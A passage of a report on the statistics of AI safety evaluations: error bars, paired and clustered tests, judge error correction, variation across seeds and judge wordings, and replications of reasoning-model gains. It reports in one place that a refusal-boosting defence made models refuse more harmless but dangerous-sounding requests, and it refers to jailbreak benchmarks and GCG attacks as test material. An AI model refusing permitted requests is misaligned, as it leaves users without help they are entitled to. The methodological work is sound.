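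The simulation favoured the Bayesian interval because the true rates came from the uniform distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian interval's coverage was still generally at least as good as the usual interval's. The average of 92.5% also understates the problem for safety tests, where true rates are often close to zero. If the true rate is 1%, 37% of tests with 100 items will find no failures, and the usual interval for each of those tests will be 0–0%.

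Miller recommends the usual normal-approximation interval because the central limit theorem holds for any test with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that this interval works with thousands of items, so the dispute is mainly about small tests. For rare harms, however, the number of failures matters more than the number of items. A test with 1,000 items and a true failure rate of 0.1% will show no failures 37% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals take a line or two of code and do no worse on large tests, so there is little reason to use the normal approximation for a safety test.

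F1 needs a different method because it isn't an average over items. Bowyer and colleagues add one to each of the four counts in the confusion matrix, draw thousands of plausible sets of true proportions from the resulting distribution, and compute F1 for each set. They take the middle 95% of those scores as the interval. In their simulations, this interval contained the true F1 about as often as it should, while the bootstrap interval contained it too rarely.

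*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* keeps to conventional intervals in its software library, evalstats, although it accepts that Bayesian intervals are more principled for small samples and closer to what people mistakenly think confidence intervals mean.

### Comparing two models

In the invented test from the start of this report, 6 of the older model's 200 first answers were harmful, compared with 1 of the newer model's 200. To judge whether that difference could be due to chance, testers compute a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally safe. Conventionally, a result is significant if p is below 0.05. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives p = 0.12 here. It tends to be too cautious, but the normal approximation gives p = 0.06, so the "83% reduction" is not significant by either test.

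In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, models in the "correct-policy" condition failed a basic safety check in 6 of 72 cases, against 1 of 72 for the unmodified models. The difference was 6.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.6 to 15.7 and p = 0.116. Correcting for the number of safety comparisons raised p to 0.579. The paper treats the difference as a hypothesis for later testing and doesn't claim that the policy makes models less safe.

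Fisher's test treats the two sets of requests as unrelated. When both models answer the same requests, testers can compare them request by request, which removes the variation from some requests being harder than others. Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference as

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × r),

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same items. If r is positive, the paired error bar is narrower than the unpaired one.

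Suppose an older model fails on 20 of 400 requests and a newer one fails on 10. Without pairing, the standard error of the 2.5-point drop is 1.3 points, and the 95% interval just includes zero. If the newer model's 10 failures are all on requests where the older one also failed, the paired standard error is 0.8 points. The newer model then does better on all 10 requests where the two differ. If the models were equally safe, that would be as unlikely as ten coin tosses all landing the same way (p = 0.002). If the newer model's 10 failures are instead all on requests that the older one handled safely, the newer model does better on 20 requests and worse on 10, and p = 0.10. The published failure rates are 5% and 2.5% in both cases, so readers need the results for individual requests to tell a convincing improvement from a doubtful one.

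The difference between 6 failures and 1 is still not statistically significant in a paired test. The p-value is 0.06 if the newer model's one failure is on an item the older model also failed, and 0.13 otherwise.

Averaging several answers per item narrows the error bar further. Wang calculated the gap between two models needed for significance on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. An unpaired comparison of models near 50% accuracy needs a gap of about 11 points. Pairing lowers that to about 8, and combining pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps this much because prediction noise is typically larger than data noise in paired comparisons, which Wang found across more than 100,000 pairs of models. All of these tests measured whether answers were correct, so the pattern may not hold for refusals.

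Testers sometimes remove prediction noise by lowering the model's temperature until it always gives its most likely answer. Miller advises against this unless the testers are studying the low temperature itself. Suppose a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across items. Lowering the temperature this far turns every chance above half into a certain success and every other chance into a certain failure, which triples the variance between items. It can also change the average score. A model with a 10% chance of answering each request harmfully at the temperature users normally get could score 0% at the lowest temperature.

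### Items that share a source

The formulas so far assume that the items are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as ten requests built from one jailbreak template. If a model resists the template, it will probably refuse all ten, so they provide less information than ten unrelated requests.

Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

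where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 25 items per group and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. The standard error grows by the square root of the design effect, in this case by a factor of 1.8.

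A clustered standard error estimates this loss from the results. It starts with the ordinary variance and adds, for every pair of items in the same group, the product of their deviations from the average. When related items tend to succeed or fail together, these products are mostly positive and the error bar widens. Miller applied the method to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, it was 10% larger.

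*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect by repeatedly drawing 100 mathematics problems from a larger pool. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The ordinary 95% interval was about the same width in both cases, and with 10 templates it contained the model's score on the full pool only 51% of the time.

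Clustered methods need a reasonable number of groups. Qiu also resampled whole groups instead of single items, a common way to allow for clustering, but this raised coverage to only 85% for the 10 templates. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, coverage was 53% when the tasks came from two software projects and zero when they came from one, because a single project gives no information about differences between projects. Coverage returned to between 93% and 98% when Qiu took ρ from earlier results on other templates or by other systems and widened the ordinary interval to match. A developer with a small jailbreak test could do the same with older results, but would have to measure ρ for jailbreaks rather than guess it, since ρ was about 0.74 for the mathematics templates and 0.04 for the software projects.

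Several responses to the same prompt also form a group. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The exact interval for this rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not publish how many were harmful. Readers therefore can't work out the rate per response, which is what users would experience.

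### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Keller and colleagues distinguish benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the items in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which extends beyond them. An interval for benchmark accuracy only has to account for variation in the sampled answers, while an interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it must also account for the choice of items.

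Two models can therefore differ on one measure and not on the other. Suppose model A always fails on 10 of 200 requests, model B always fails on 5 different ones, and neither fails on any other request. Their failure rates on this test are 5% and 2.5%, and resampling their answers will not change those rates, so the difference in benchmark accuracy is certain. To claim that B is safer on similar requests, testers have to account for the random choice of requests. The standard error of the difference is then 1.9 points, and the interval runs from −1.3 to 6.3 points, so a slightly different set of requests could have made A look safer.

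NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes work by Keller and colleagues, explains that the usual standard error over items is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. A developer who claims only that a model improved on a fixed list of requests can therefore justify a narrower error bar. That claim is weaker than one about generalized accuracy, and readers may not notice the difference.

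Keller and colleagues propose a third way of calculating the interval, using a generalized linear mixed model. In a simple version,

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the item,

where p is the chance of a correct answer. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates how widely they spread. They tried it on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages). Estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averages, but the intervals were often narrower.

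The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about how difficulty varies, though the method provides some ways to check them. It also separates inconsistency on a single item from differences between items. For instance, a group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. On word problems about tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about logical fallacies, they were less consistent on each question, but their performance varied less between questions. This distinction would also matter to safety testers, because a few requests that always elicit harmful answers call for a different fix than many that occasionally do. None of the three benchmarks tests safety, though, and a bell curve may fit badly when most requests never elicit a harmful answer.

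### How many items a test needs

Power is the probability that a test will find a significant difference if there is a real one of a given size. For 80% power at the usual significance level, Miller's formula can be written as

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²,

where δ is the difference to detect and V is the variance of the difference between the two models on a single item. To detect a fall from 5% to 2.5% with one answer per item and separate sets of items, V is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.025 × 0.975, or about 0.072. The test then needs about 900 items per model. If both models answer the same items and the newer one fails only where the older one did, V falls to 0.024 and about 310 items are enough. If their failures are unrelated, pairing saves nothing.

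In an example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 items, and so recommends that new tests have at least 1,000. The calculation uses a variance of 1/9, but its stated assumptions imply 1/12, which would reduce the number of items to about 730. Even so, safety tests that look for small changes in rare failures need more items. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes 4,670 prompts per model. An evaluator using AdvBench's 520 prompts would detect that fall about 23% of the time, and one using HarmBench's 400 would detect it about 19% of the time.

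Low power also inflates the gains that get reported. With 200 separate items per model, a true fall from 5% to 2.5% has only about a 26% chance of reaching significance. Only an observed fall of at least about 3.7 percentage points, roughly one and a half times the true fall, would be significant. If developers publish only significant improvements, small tests will overstate them even when every calculation is correct.

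For a single model, a clean result can be strong evidence if the harm is common enough. Kaur calculates how strongly a clean result on 520 prompts favours the lower of two possible harm rates. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the result multiplies the odds in favour of the lower one by about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies the odds by only 1.3. Kaur concludes that larger benchmarks are not a practical answer for very rare harms, and that developers need other kinds of evidence.

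*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a study of models before and after training on secure code. Two thousand outputs per model typically contain no failures, which puts an upper bound of about 0.15% on both failure rates but doesn't show whether the training made failures rarer. The paper's method reverses the effect of the training to make failures more common, measures the failure rate in the altered model, and uses it to estimate the rate in the unaltered one. This takes far fewer outputs than direct counting, but the estimate depends on how well the relationship carries over to the unaltered model.

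### Errors that more items don't remove

An error bar describes the variation around whatever the test measures, so if the metric is misleading, the error bar will be too. In the earlier example with 100 batches, the detector that never flagged anything had a per-batch F1 of 0.80, with a standard error over batches of 0.04, which makes its score look both respectable and precise.

Benchmark items may also differ from the prompts a model receives in use. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.06 to the real queries. An upper limit from a benchmark therefore can't be applied to ordinary traffic without further evidence. The comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks, because most real users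 aren't attackers.

A judge's mistakes cause a similar problem. The judge in an earlier example caught 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones, which turned a true rate of 3% into an expected score of 12.1%. With 1,000 answers, the usual interval around that score would be about 10.1% to 14.1%. With 100,000 answers, it would shrink to about 11.9% to 12.3%, even further from the true rate.

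Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine the standard correction for a judge's error rates with an interval that allows for uncertainty about those rates. Written for harmful answers, the variance of the corrected rate α is approximately

[s(1 − s)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²,

where s is the judge's raw score, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers that people have labelled to check the judge.

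Suppose people have labelled 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers, and the judge has scored 1,000 new ones. The correction lowers the estimate from 12.1% to 3%, but its standard error is 4.4 points. Scoring an unlimited number of new answers would reduce that only to 4.2 points. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 100 harmless answers, because a small error in the false-positive rate shifts the corrected estimate a lot when most answers are harmless. Labelling 2,000 harmless answers instead would cut the standard error to about 1.8 points. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend a small pilot sample to find out which kind of label is worth collecting. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates and their intervals can become unstable with few labels, and that checks on a poor judge can reveal the problem without solving it.

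The wording of a judge's instructions can matter as much as the judge's accuracy. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), one judge model scored answers under 12 versions of its instructions. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Across six models, the range averaged 13.4 percentage points, and 10.8 points when only the surface wording changed. Simulations in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) indicate that ordinary confidence intervals miss the true value more often as the number of items grows, because the interval narrows while the variation from the choice of prompt and judge stays the same. A tester can measure that variation by scoring the same answers under several reasonable sets of instructions.

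## Experiments that repeat the same evaluation with new seeds

Error-bar formulas predict how much a score should vary by chance. Several teams have measured this variation directly by repeating an evaluation and changing only a seed. A sampling seed affects which words a finished model picks when it answers. A training seed affects random choices during training, such as the order of the examples, so each new training seed produces a different model.

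### The same model asked again

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave four open-weight chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every request with five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Larsen counted a request as a flip if its five answers at one temperature didn't all get the same label.

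| Share of requests that flipped, by temperature | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% | 12.0% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 15.4% | 17.6% | 12.7% | 9.9% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 20.1% | 18.6% | 17.2% | 11.3% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 22.8% | 18.4% | 23.6% | 12.6% | 19.4% |

At temperature 0 a model should always give its most likely answer, but rounding in the graphics chips that run it can change a close choice between two words. This is one cause of the flips in that row. Llama gave five identical answers to 73.4% of requests at temperature 0, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. The judge caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0, because it gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 requests that the model had answered identically all five times.

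The flip rate also depends on how many labels the judge uses. With three labels, 24.9% of requests flipped across their 20 answers. The rate fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial help as compliance, and to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial help as refusal. Requests for copyrighted text were especially unstable for Llama, perhaps because it's unclear whether supplying the text does harm.

Even with a high flip rate, the overall score is more stable than the individual results, because flips in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a fifth of the 876 requests each had a 50% chance of getting a harmful answer, and the results for the rest never changed. The overall rate of harmful answers would then vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. On a 100-request test with the same proportions, the standard deviation would be 2.2 points, which is enough to produce what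 looks like a meaningful gain.

Larsen's advice on repeated samples is about labeling individual requests. For Llama, a single answer matched the majority label from five seeds 98.7% of the time at temperature 0. At temperature 1, one answer matched it 90.3% of the time and three answers matched it 94.8%. Larsen recommends one answer per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when testers pool results across temperatures. These recommended counts are probably too low, because the majority label comes from the same five answers that were tested against it. Testers who want only an overall rate can often gain more by adding requests than by repeating the ones they have.

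### The same recipe trained again

New training seeds can change a safety score much more. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models (trained them further on a comparatively small data set) on two ordinary sets of instructions. They repeated each run with five seeds and tested the results on 440 harmful requests from the benchmark SORRY-Bench. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that difference came from sampling, since the models answered at temperature 0.7.

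A researcher who took the 82% run as the baseline and the 73% run as the "defended" model could report a 9-point improvement from a defence that did nothing. The study's main finding, that fine-tuning made the open-weight models substantially more harmful, held with every seed. The effect of temperature on the Llama models was smaller, and the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a single run could have given the opposite result.

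*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* starts a stage earlier, at pretraining, when a model first learns from a huge body of text. The study pretrained three models on each of 25 data sets, then gave each model two separate safety-training runs, which produced 150 models. It then measured how often each of the 150 failed to refuse a jailbreak prompt.

Estimating a data set's average score from one model gave a standard error of 3.44 points. The averages varied between data sets with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so the noise was about as large as the differences being measured. Comparing two data sets using one model for each put them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time. Using three pretraining runs per data set reduced the standard error to 1.99 points.

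The ranking of attacks was even less stable. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates on a model was still the most effective in 67% of comparisons after a new round of safety training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run on the same data. A developer who patches the most effective template and then trains a new model may therefore be defending against an attack that no longer ranks first.

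Publishing the seed doesn't solve the problem. The researchers pretrained one model two more times from its original seed, on their own hardware. The patterns of jailbreaks that worked had an average correlation of 0.844 across the three models, compared with 0.814 for models from different seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a pretraining run. Tiny differences in the chips' arithmetic seem to build up over a long run until the seed hardly matters.

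A study outside safety found a wide spread between seeds in a model with 36 billion parameters, so the problem is not limited to small models like these. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration with three different seeds and scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a reasoning benchmark, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They describe this variation as roughly twice the sampling error, the uncertainty from having only 1,000 test items.

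Every accuracy effect they had measured, including those of better data and a different training schedule, was smaller than the 7.7-point range across the three runs. They report that the check took one extra training run and invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. But three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The spread of one metric also can't be used to estimate the spread of another, because other measures hardly varied. All three models almost always reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words.

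New seeds can also reverse the sign of an effect. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested methods in which a model learns from its own answers. One method, which trains on the majority answer, changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points across three seeds. Another, STaR, gained 5.6, 5.6 and 6.9 points. Both methods would have appeared to improve accuracy if only the first seed had been run.

### A reworded judge is a different instrument

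Changing the judge's instructions can move a score further than most of these seeds did, but it is a different kind of variation. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* tested 12 versions of the instructions with the same judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the same answers from DeepSeek V3. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. A developer who used the strictest version for last year's report and the most lenient for this year's could announce a 65% reduction in harmful answers without changing the model.

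The 12 versions came from four designs, with three wordings of each. In some, the judge had to check each claim separately, and in others it gave one overall verdict. Some gave the judge the role of an expert. These design choices mattered less than the wording. For DeepSeek, three wordings of a single design differed by as much as 20.1 points, although all three used the same definition of harm.

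Averaging over many seeds brings the score closer to a fixed value, because each seed is a fresh draw from the same process. A new wording, however, changes what the judge counts as harmful. In this study, the third wording produced higher average rates than the other two in all four designs, which is a systematic difference rather than random noise. The study had no human labels to show which wording was most accurate, so nobody knows whether averaging over the 12 versions of the judge would give an accurate rate.

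Using the same wording for every model removes the most obvious unfairness, but the size of the gap between models still depends on which wording is used. DeepSeek's rate was 10.1 points higher than GPT-4.1's under one wording and 32.3 points higher under another. The wording can also change which model looks safer. GLM-5 looked less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one wording (7.9% against 5.8%) and safer under another (15.0% against 16.8%).

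Most of the sensitivity to wording came from requests about copyright, where the rate moved by 39.6 points, compared with 5.4 points or less in every other category. A test without copyright requests might therefore be much less sensitive. Scoring rules can have a similar effect. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) changed only the treatment of "ambiguous" verdicts and found that the safety rankings of 26 small models shifted.

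### What picking the best seed is worth

Suppose a developer runs a method with several seeds and publishes the best result. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected size of the resulting gain depends only on the number of seeds and the standard deviation between them:

| Seeds tried | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Gain if the standard deviation is 3 points |
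|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.5 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6.7 points |

If scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, a method that does nothing will appear to gain 3.5 points on average when the best of its five runs is compared with the baseline's average. The best run will beat that average 97% of the time, because it fails only if all five runs fall below it (1/2⁵, or about 3%).

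Reporting the best of five seeds for both the new method and the baseline cancels the bias only if their scores vary equally. If the new method's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and the baseline's have 3, the new method still gains 2.3 points on the baseline, on average, merely because its scores vary more.

A developer can inflate a score in the same way without trying seeds on purpose, for example by trying five learning rates that make no real difference and keeping the one with the best test score. We also can't tell from a seed's high rank how someone chose it, and this applies to the jailbreak detector whose released seeds ranked first or second among about 50.

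Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effect of seed selection on 2,047 tabular data sets, using simple classifiers instead of language models. Reporting the best of ten seeds raised AUROC by 0.045 on average and inflated the score on 92% of the data sets. The effect vanished in data sets with about 5,000 rows or more, because there was less noise to exploit.

Larger tests won't always help with language models, because two training runs can produce models that really differ in safety. A developer who trains five models and releases the safest may have a safer product, and can check this by testing it on new requests. But that result wouldn't show that the training method makes models safer. When only the sampling seed changes, every run tests the same model, so the whole gain from picking the best run is due to chance.

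### A gain that survived new seeds

Some improvements are far too large for seed selection to explain. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, looked for the parts of a language model that respond to harmful requests and produce refusals. They then multiplied the output weights of those parts by 1.5 or 2, with no further training. To test this defence, they repeated an evaluation with 100 GCG jailbreak prompts using five generation seeds on each of six models. The safety rate is the share of answers that the judge, Llama Guard, considered harmless, shown here as a mean and standard deviation:

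| Model | Original | With the defence | Gain in points | Gain when attackers target the defended model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 80.2% ± 2.8 | 99.4% ± 0.8 | 19.2 | 21 |
| Llama 2 | 55.8% ± 1.8 | 95.4% ± 1.4 | 39.6 | 34 |
| Mistral | 44.8% ± 4.8 | 95.0% ± 0.6 | 50.2 | 26 |
| Guanaco | 13.0% ± 2.7 | 53.8% ± 3.6 | 40.8 | 8 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 29.4% ± 3.2 | 93.4% ± 1.4 | 64.0 | 40 |
| Qwen 3 | 55.6% ± 2.7 | 100% ± 0 | 44.4 | 36 |

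The smallest gain in the five-seed test was 19.2 points, on Llama 3. With that model's original standard deviation of 2.8 points, picking the best of five runs would add about 3.3 points, so chance in generating the answers can't account for the result.

The last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers generated new GCG attacks against the defended models. The average gain was 27.5 points, compared with 43.0 in the five-seed test. Most of the improvement remained, but changing the attack affected the gain far more than changing the seed. Guanaco's remaining gain of 8 points could be due to chance, given the spread between seeds in the first test.

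The defence also made five of the six models refuse more often on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Mistral's refusal rate on these requests rose from 31.6% to 48.3%. Repeating a test of only harmful requests with more seeds would not show these increases.

### How many seeds are enough

The answer depends on the size of the gain relative to the spread between seeds. For a comparison with 80% power, the number of seeds needed on each side is roughly

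2 × (2.8 × σ/δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ is the true gain. With a σ of 3 points, establishing a gain of 3.5 points takes about 12 seeds per side. Picking the best of five can produce a gain of the same size from nothing.

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two designs for a game-playing agent, gives similar figures from measured data. It also warns that extra seeds can't make up for too few test items. The advice in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), a study of the inner workings of language models, came after a control result of 36% turned out to be the highest of nine seeds; the other eight averaged 8%.

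| Source | What varies | Seeds recommended or needed |
|---|---|---|
| Larsen | Sampled answers | 1 at temperature 0, 3 at low temperatures, more at higher ones, 10 when pooling temperatures |
| *Spectral Probe-Circuits* | Random choice of a control group | At least 5 if an effect is large or has an unexpected sign, otherwise 1 |
| *Memory or a Clock?* | Training run | 3 for a gap of 20 points, 11 for 10 points, 43 for 5 points |
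| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Training run | About 11 per side for 6.3 points, about 40 for 3.2 points (90% power) |

Developers who repeat only surprising results won't recheck a lucky gain from their own method, because they expect the method to work.

Researchers often repeat an evaluation with three seeds, which is enough to expose a wildly unstable result but not to establish a small gain. *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025), a study of conventional classifiers, compared results from three seeds with results from 100. In one case, the average difference between two methods was about −0.05 over three seeds and +0.004 over all 100.

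Every method in a comparison should also get the extra seeds. *HARC* (2026) retrained its own safety defence with three seeds and found that its conclusions held, but ran the rival defences with only one. If every method has the same standard deviation σ across seeds, the standard error of the difference between two methods is 1.15σ when one has three seeds and the other has one, compared with 0.82σ when both have three.

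### When only one training run is affordable

Collecting more answers from a finished model is comparatively cheap. Fine-tuning costs more, though not always much. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $17.42 or $37.95 per run to fine-tune GPT-4o mini in 2025, depending on the data set, so five runs would cost about $87 or $190. Even at these prices, they used several seeds only for the cheaper data set. Pretraining costs far more. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* cites a project in which each run of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 A100 GPU-hours.

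A developer who trains a model only once can still make a sound claim about that model. *SHARD* (2026), which introduces a safety-training method, doesn't retrain every model with several seeds because that was too expensive. It instead generates five sets of answers to 50 prompts from each of two trained models. The results varied by only a few points, which suggests that sampling noise doesn't explain the gains. The paper acknowledges that repeating the evaluation is no substitute for retraining.

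Repeating only the final stage of training only partly solves the problem. In the study of 150 models, the safety-training seed accounted for 19% of the variance in how often models failed, and the pretraining run for 32%. A developer who repeated only the safety training would therefore miss more than half of the variation between models trained on the same data. This is acceptable when the claim is about one particular pretrained model, but not when it is about the method in general.

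Developers can also take an estimate of the spread from earlier work. With the 3.44-point standard error from that study, the difference between two single models has a standard error of 4.9 points, so a gain would have to exceed about 9.5 points to be statistically significant. The estimate may be wrong for a different model or benchmark, but it is a better guess than zero, which developers assume when they compare two single runs without any estimate of the spread.

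Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider whether one run on each of five models is more informative than five runs on one. The first design tests whether a gain appears across models, and the second tests whether it recurs on the same model. A developer who can do neither should at least choose the seed before seeing any results and report that the training ran only once. Choosing the seed in advance removes the bias from picking the best run, although the single result may still be lucky.

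## Replications of published gains in machine learning

In a replication, someone runs the old and new methods again under one protocol and measures how much of a published gain is left. This can show how much of a particular gain came from chance or a counting rule, whereas repeated runs and calculations show only how far each could move a score. Replicators often change several conditions at once, so they may find that a gain has shrunk without learning which condition was responsible.

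### Reasoning models under one protocol

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. Other teams soon published small models they had trained to reason better, and cited scores on mathematics tests as evidence. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested 23 such models on six of these tests.

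The developers' own scores were hard to compare. Some teams had averaged the scores of 64 answers to each problem, while others had scored only one. The maximum answer length ranged from about 3,000 tokens to 32,768, and the teams had used at least seven software packages. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran every model with the same software on the same type of rented computer, and tuned the sampling settings for each model. They used ten seeds on the three smallest tests and three seeds on the others. The seeds affected only how the models sampled their answers, because the researchers did not retrain any models.

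AIME'24, one of the most cited tests, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. When the researchers ran nine models with 20 seeds each, scores varied by up to 15 points. They call this a standard deviation, but independent answers to 30 problems can't produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the 15 points are more plausibly the gap between a model's best and worst runs. In their main results, the standard deviations on AIME'24 are mostly between 3 and 7 points. R1-Distill 1.5B, the starting model for many of the others, had a standard deviation of 4.8 points. A developer who reported the best of five runs of that model would gain 5.6 points on average from luck alone.

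Hardware also affected scores. One model's AIME'24 score, averaged over ten seeds, differed by up to 8 points between five computing clusters. Chance would explain about half of that difference, since the highest and lowest of five such averages would typically be about 4 points apart.

These are some of the gains that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured, in percentage points over each model's starting point:

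| Model | Starting point | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement learning* | | | | |
| Open-RS (average of three versions) | R1-Distill 1.5B | +1.3 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| STILL-3 | R1-Distill 1.5B | +6.0 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill 1.5B | +7.6 | +4.7 | +3.0 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill 1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 | +2.9 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5 Math 7B | +10.0 | −0.9 | +12.2 |
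| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5 Math 7B | +7.3 | +0.1 | +15.1 |
| *Supervised fine-tuning* | | | | |
| s1.1 | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | +6.7 | +13.7 | +3.7 |
| OpenThinker | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | +18.2 | +18.7 | +11.2 |
| OpenThinker2 | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | +40.7 | +33.7 | +4.5 |

Open-RS is the clearest case of a reported gain that shrank on retesting. Its developers had reported gains of 10–15% on AIME, AMC'23 (a 40-problem test) and a set of olympiad problems. In the retest, its three versions gained an average of 0.9 points across the three tests, and none was significantly better than the starting model.

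DeepScaleR's gain was replicated. The model gained 8.3 points on AIME'24, about three standard errors, and almost as much on AIME'25, a different set of problems. STILL-3 gained 6.0 points on AIME'24, more than two standard errors, but at most 1.7 points on the other five tests. The paper counts it among the models with no significant improvement, which fits those five tests better than it fits AIME'24. One of the paper's charts shows every new model's gain within the spread of single runs of R1-Distill, but this comparison is too strict, because an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run.

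Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct answers, while supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate worked examples. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that the gains from reinforcement learning were modest and often did not carry over to new problems. LIMR and Oat-Zero, for instance, improved by 7 to 10 points on AIME'24 but not at all on AIME'25, whereas the supervised models improved on both.

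The contrast doesn't establish that supervised fine-tuning is the better method. The worked examples used for fine-tuning came from larger, much stronger models. R1-Distill had already been fine-tuned this way, which left less for reinforcement learning to add. One exception was Open Reasoner Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning and beat the standard instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B on five of the six tests. All the retested models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the results date from April 2025.

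Even a gain that a retest confirms can depend on the choice of tests. OpenThinker2 scored far higher than OpenThinker on both AIME tests. It scored lower on the three tests that its developers had left out of their announcement, including MATH500 (81.6% versus 88.3%) and the olympiad problems (46.9% versus 55.6%).

### The earlier record

Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks learn by trial and error, had already found the same problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) tested well-known algorithms for teaching simulated bodies to move. The results depended on the random seed, the settings and even which team's code was used.

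*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) describes an experiment in which Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times with the same settings but a different random seed each time, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two averages looked like the results of different algorithms. A researcher who had given the groups different names could have published the gap as an improvement, though it was entirely due to chance. Every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, had used five seeds or fewer.

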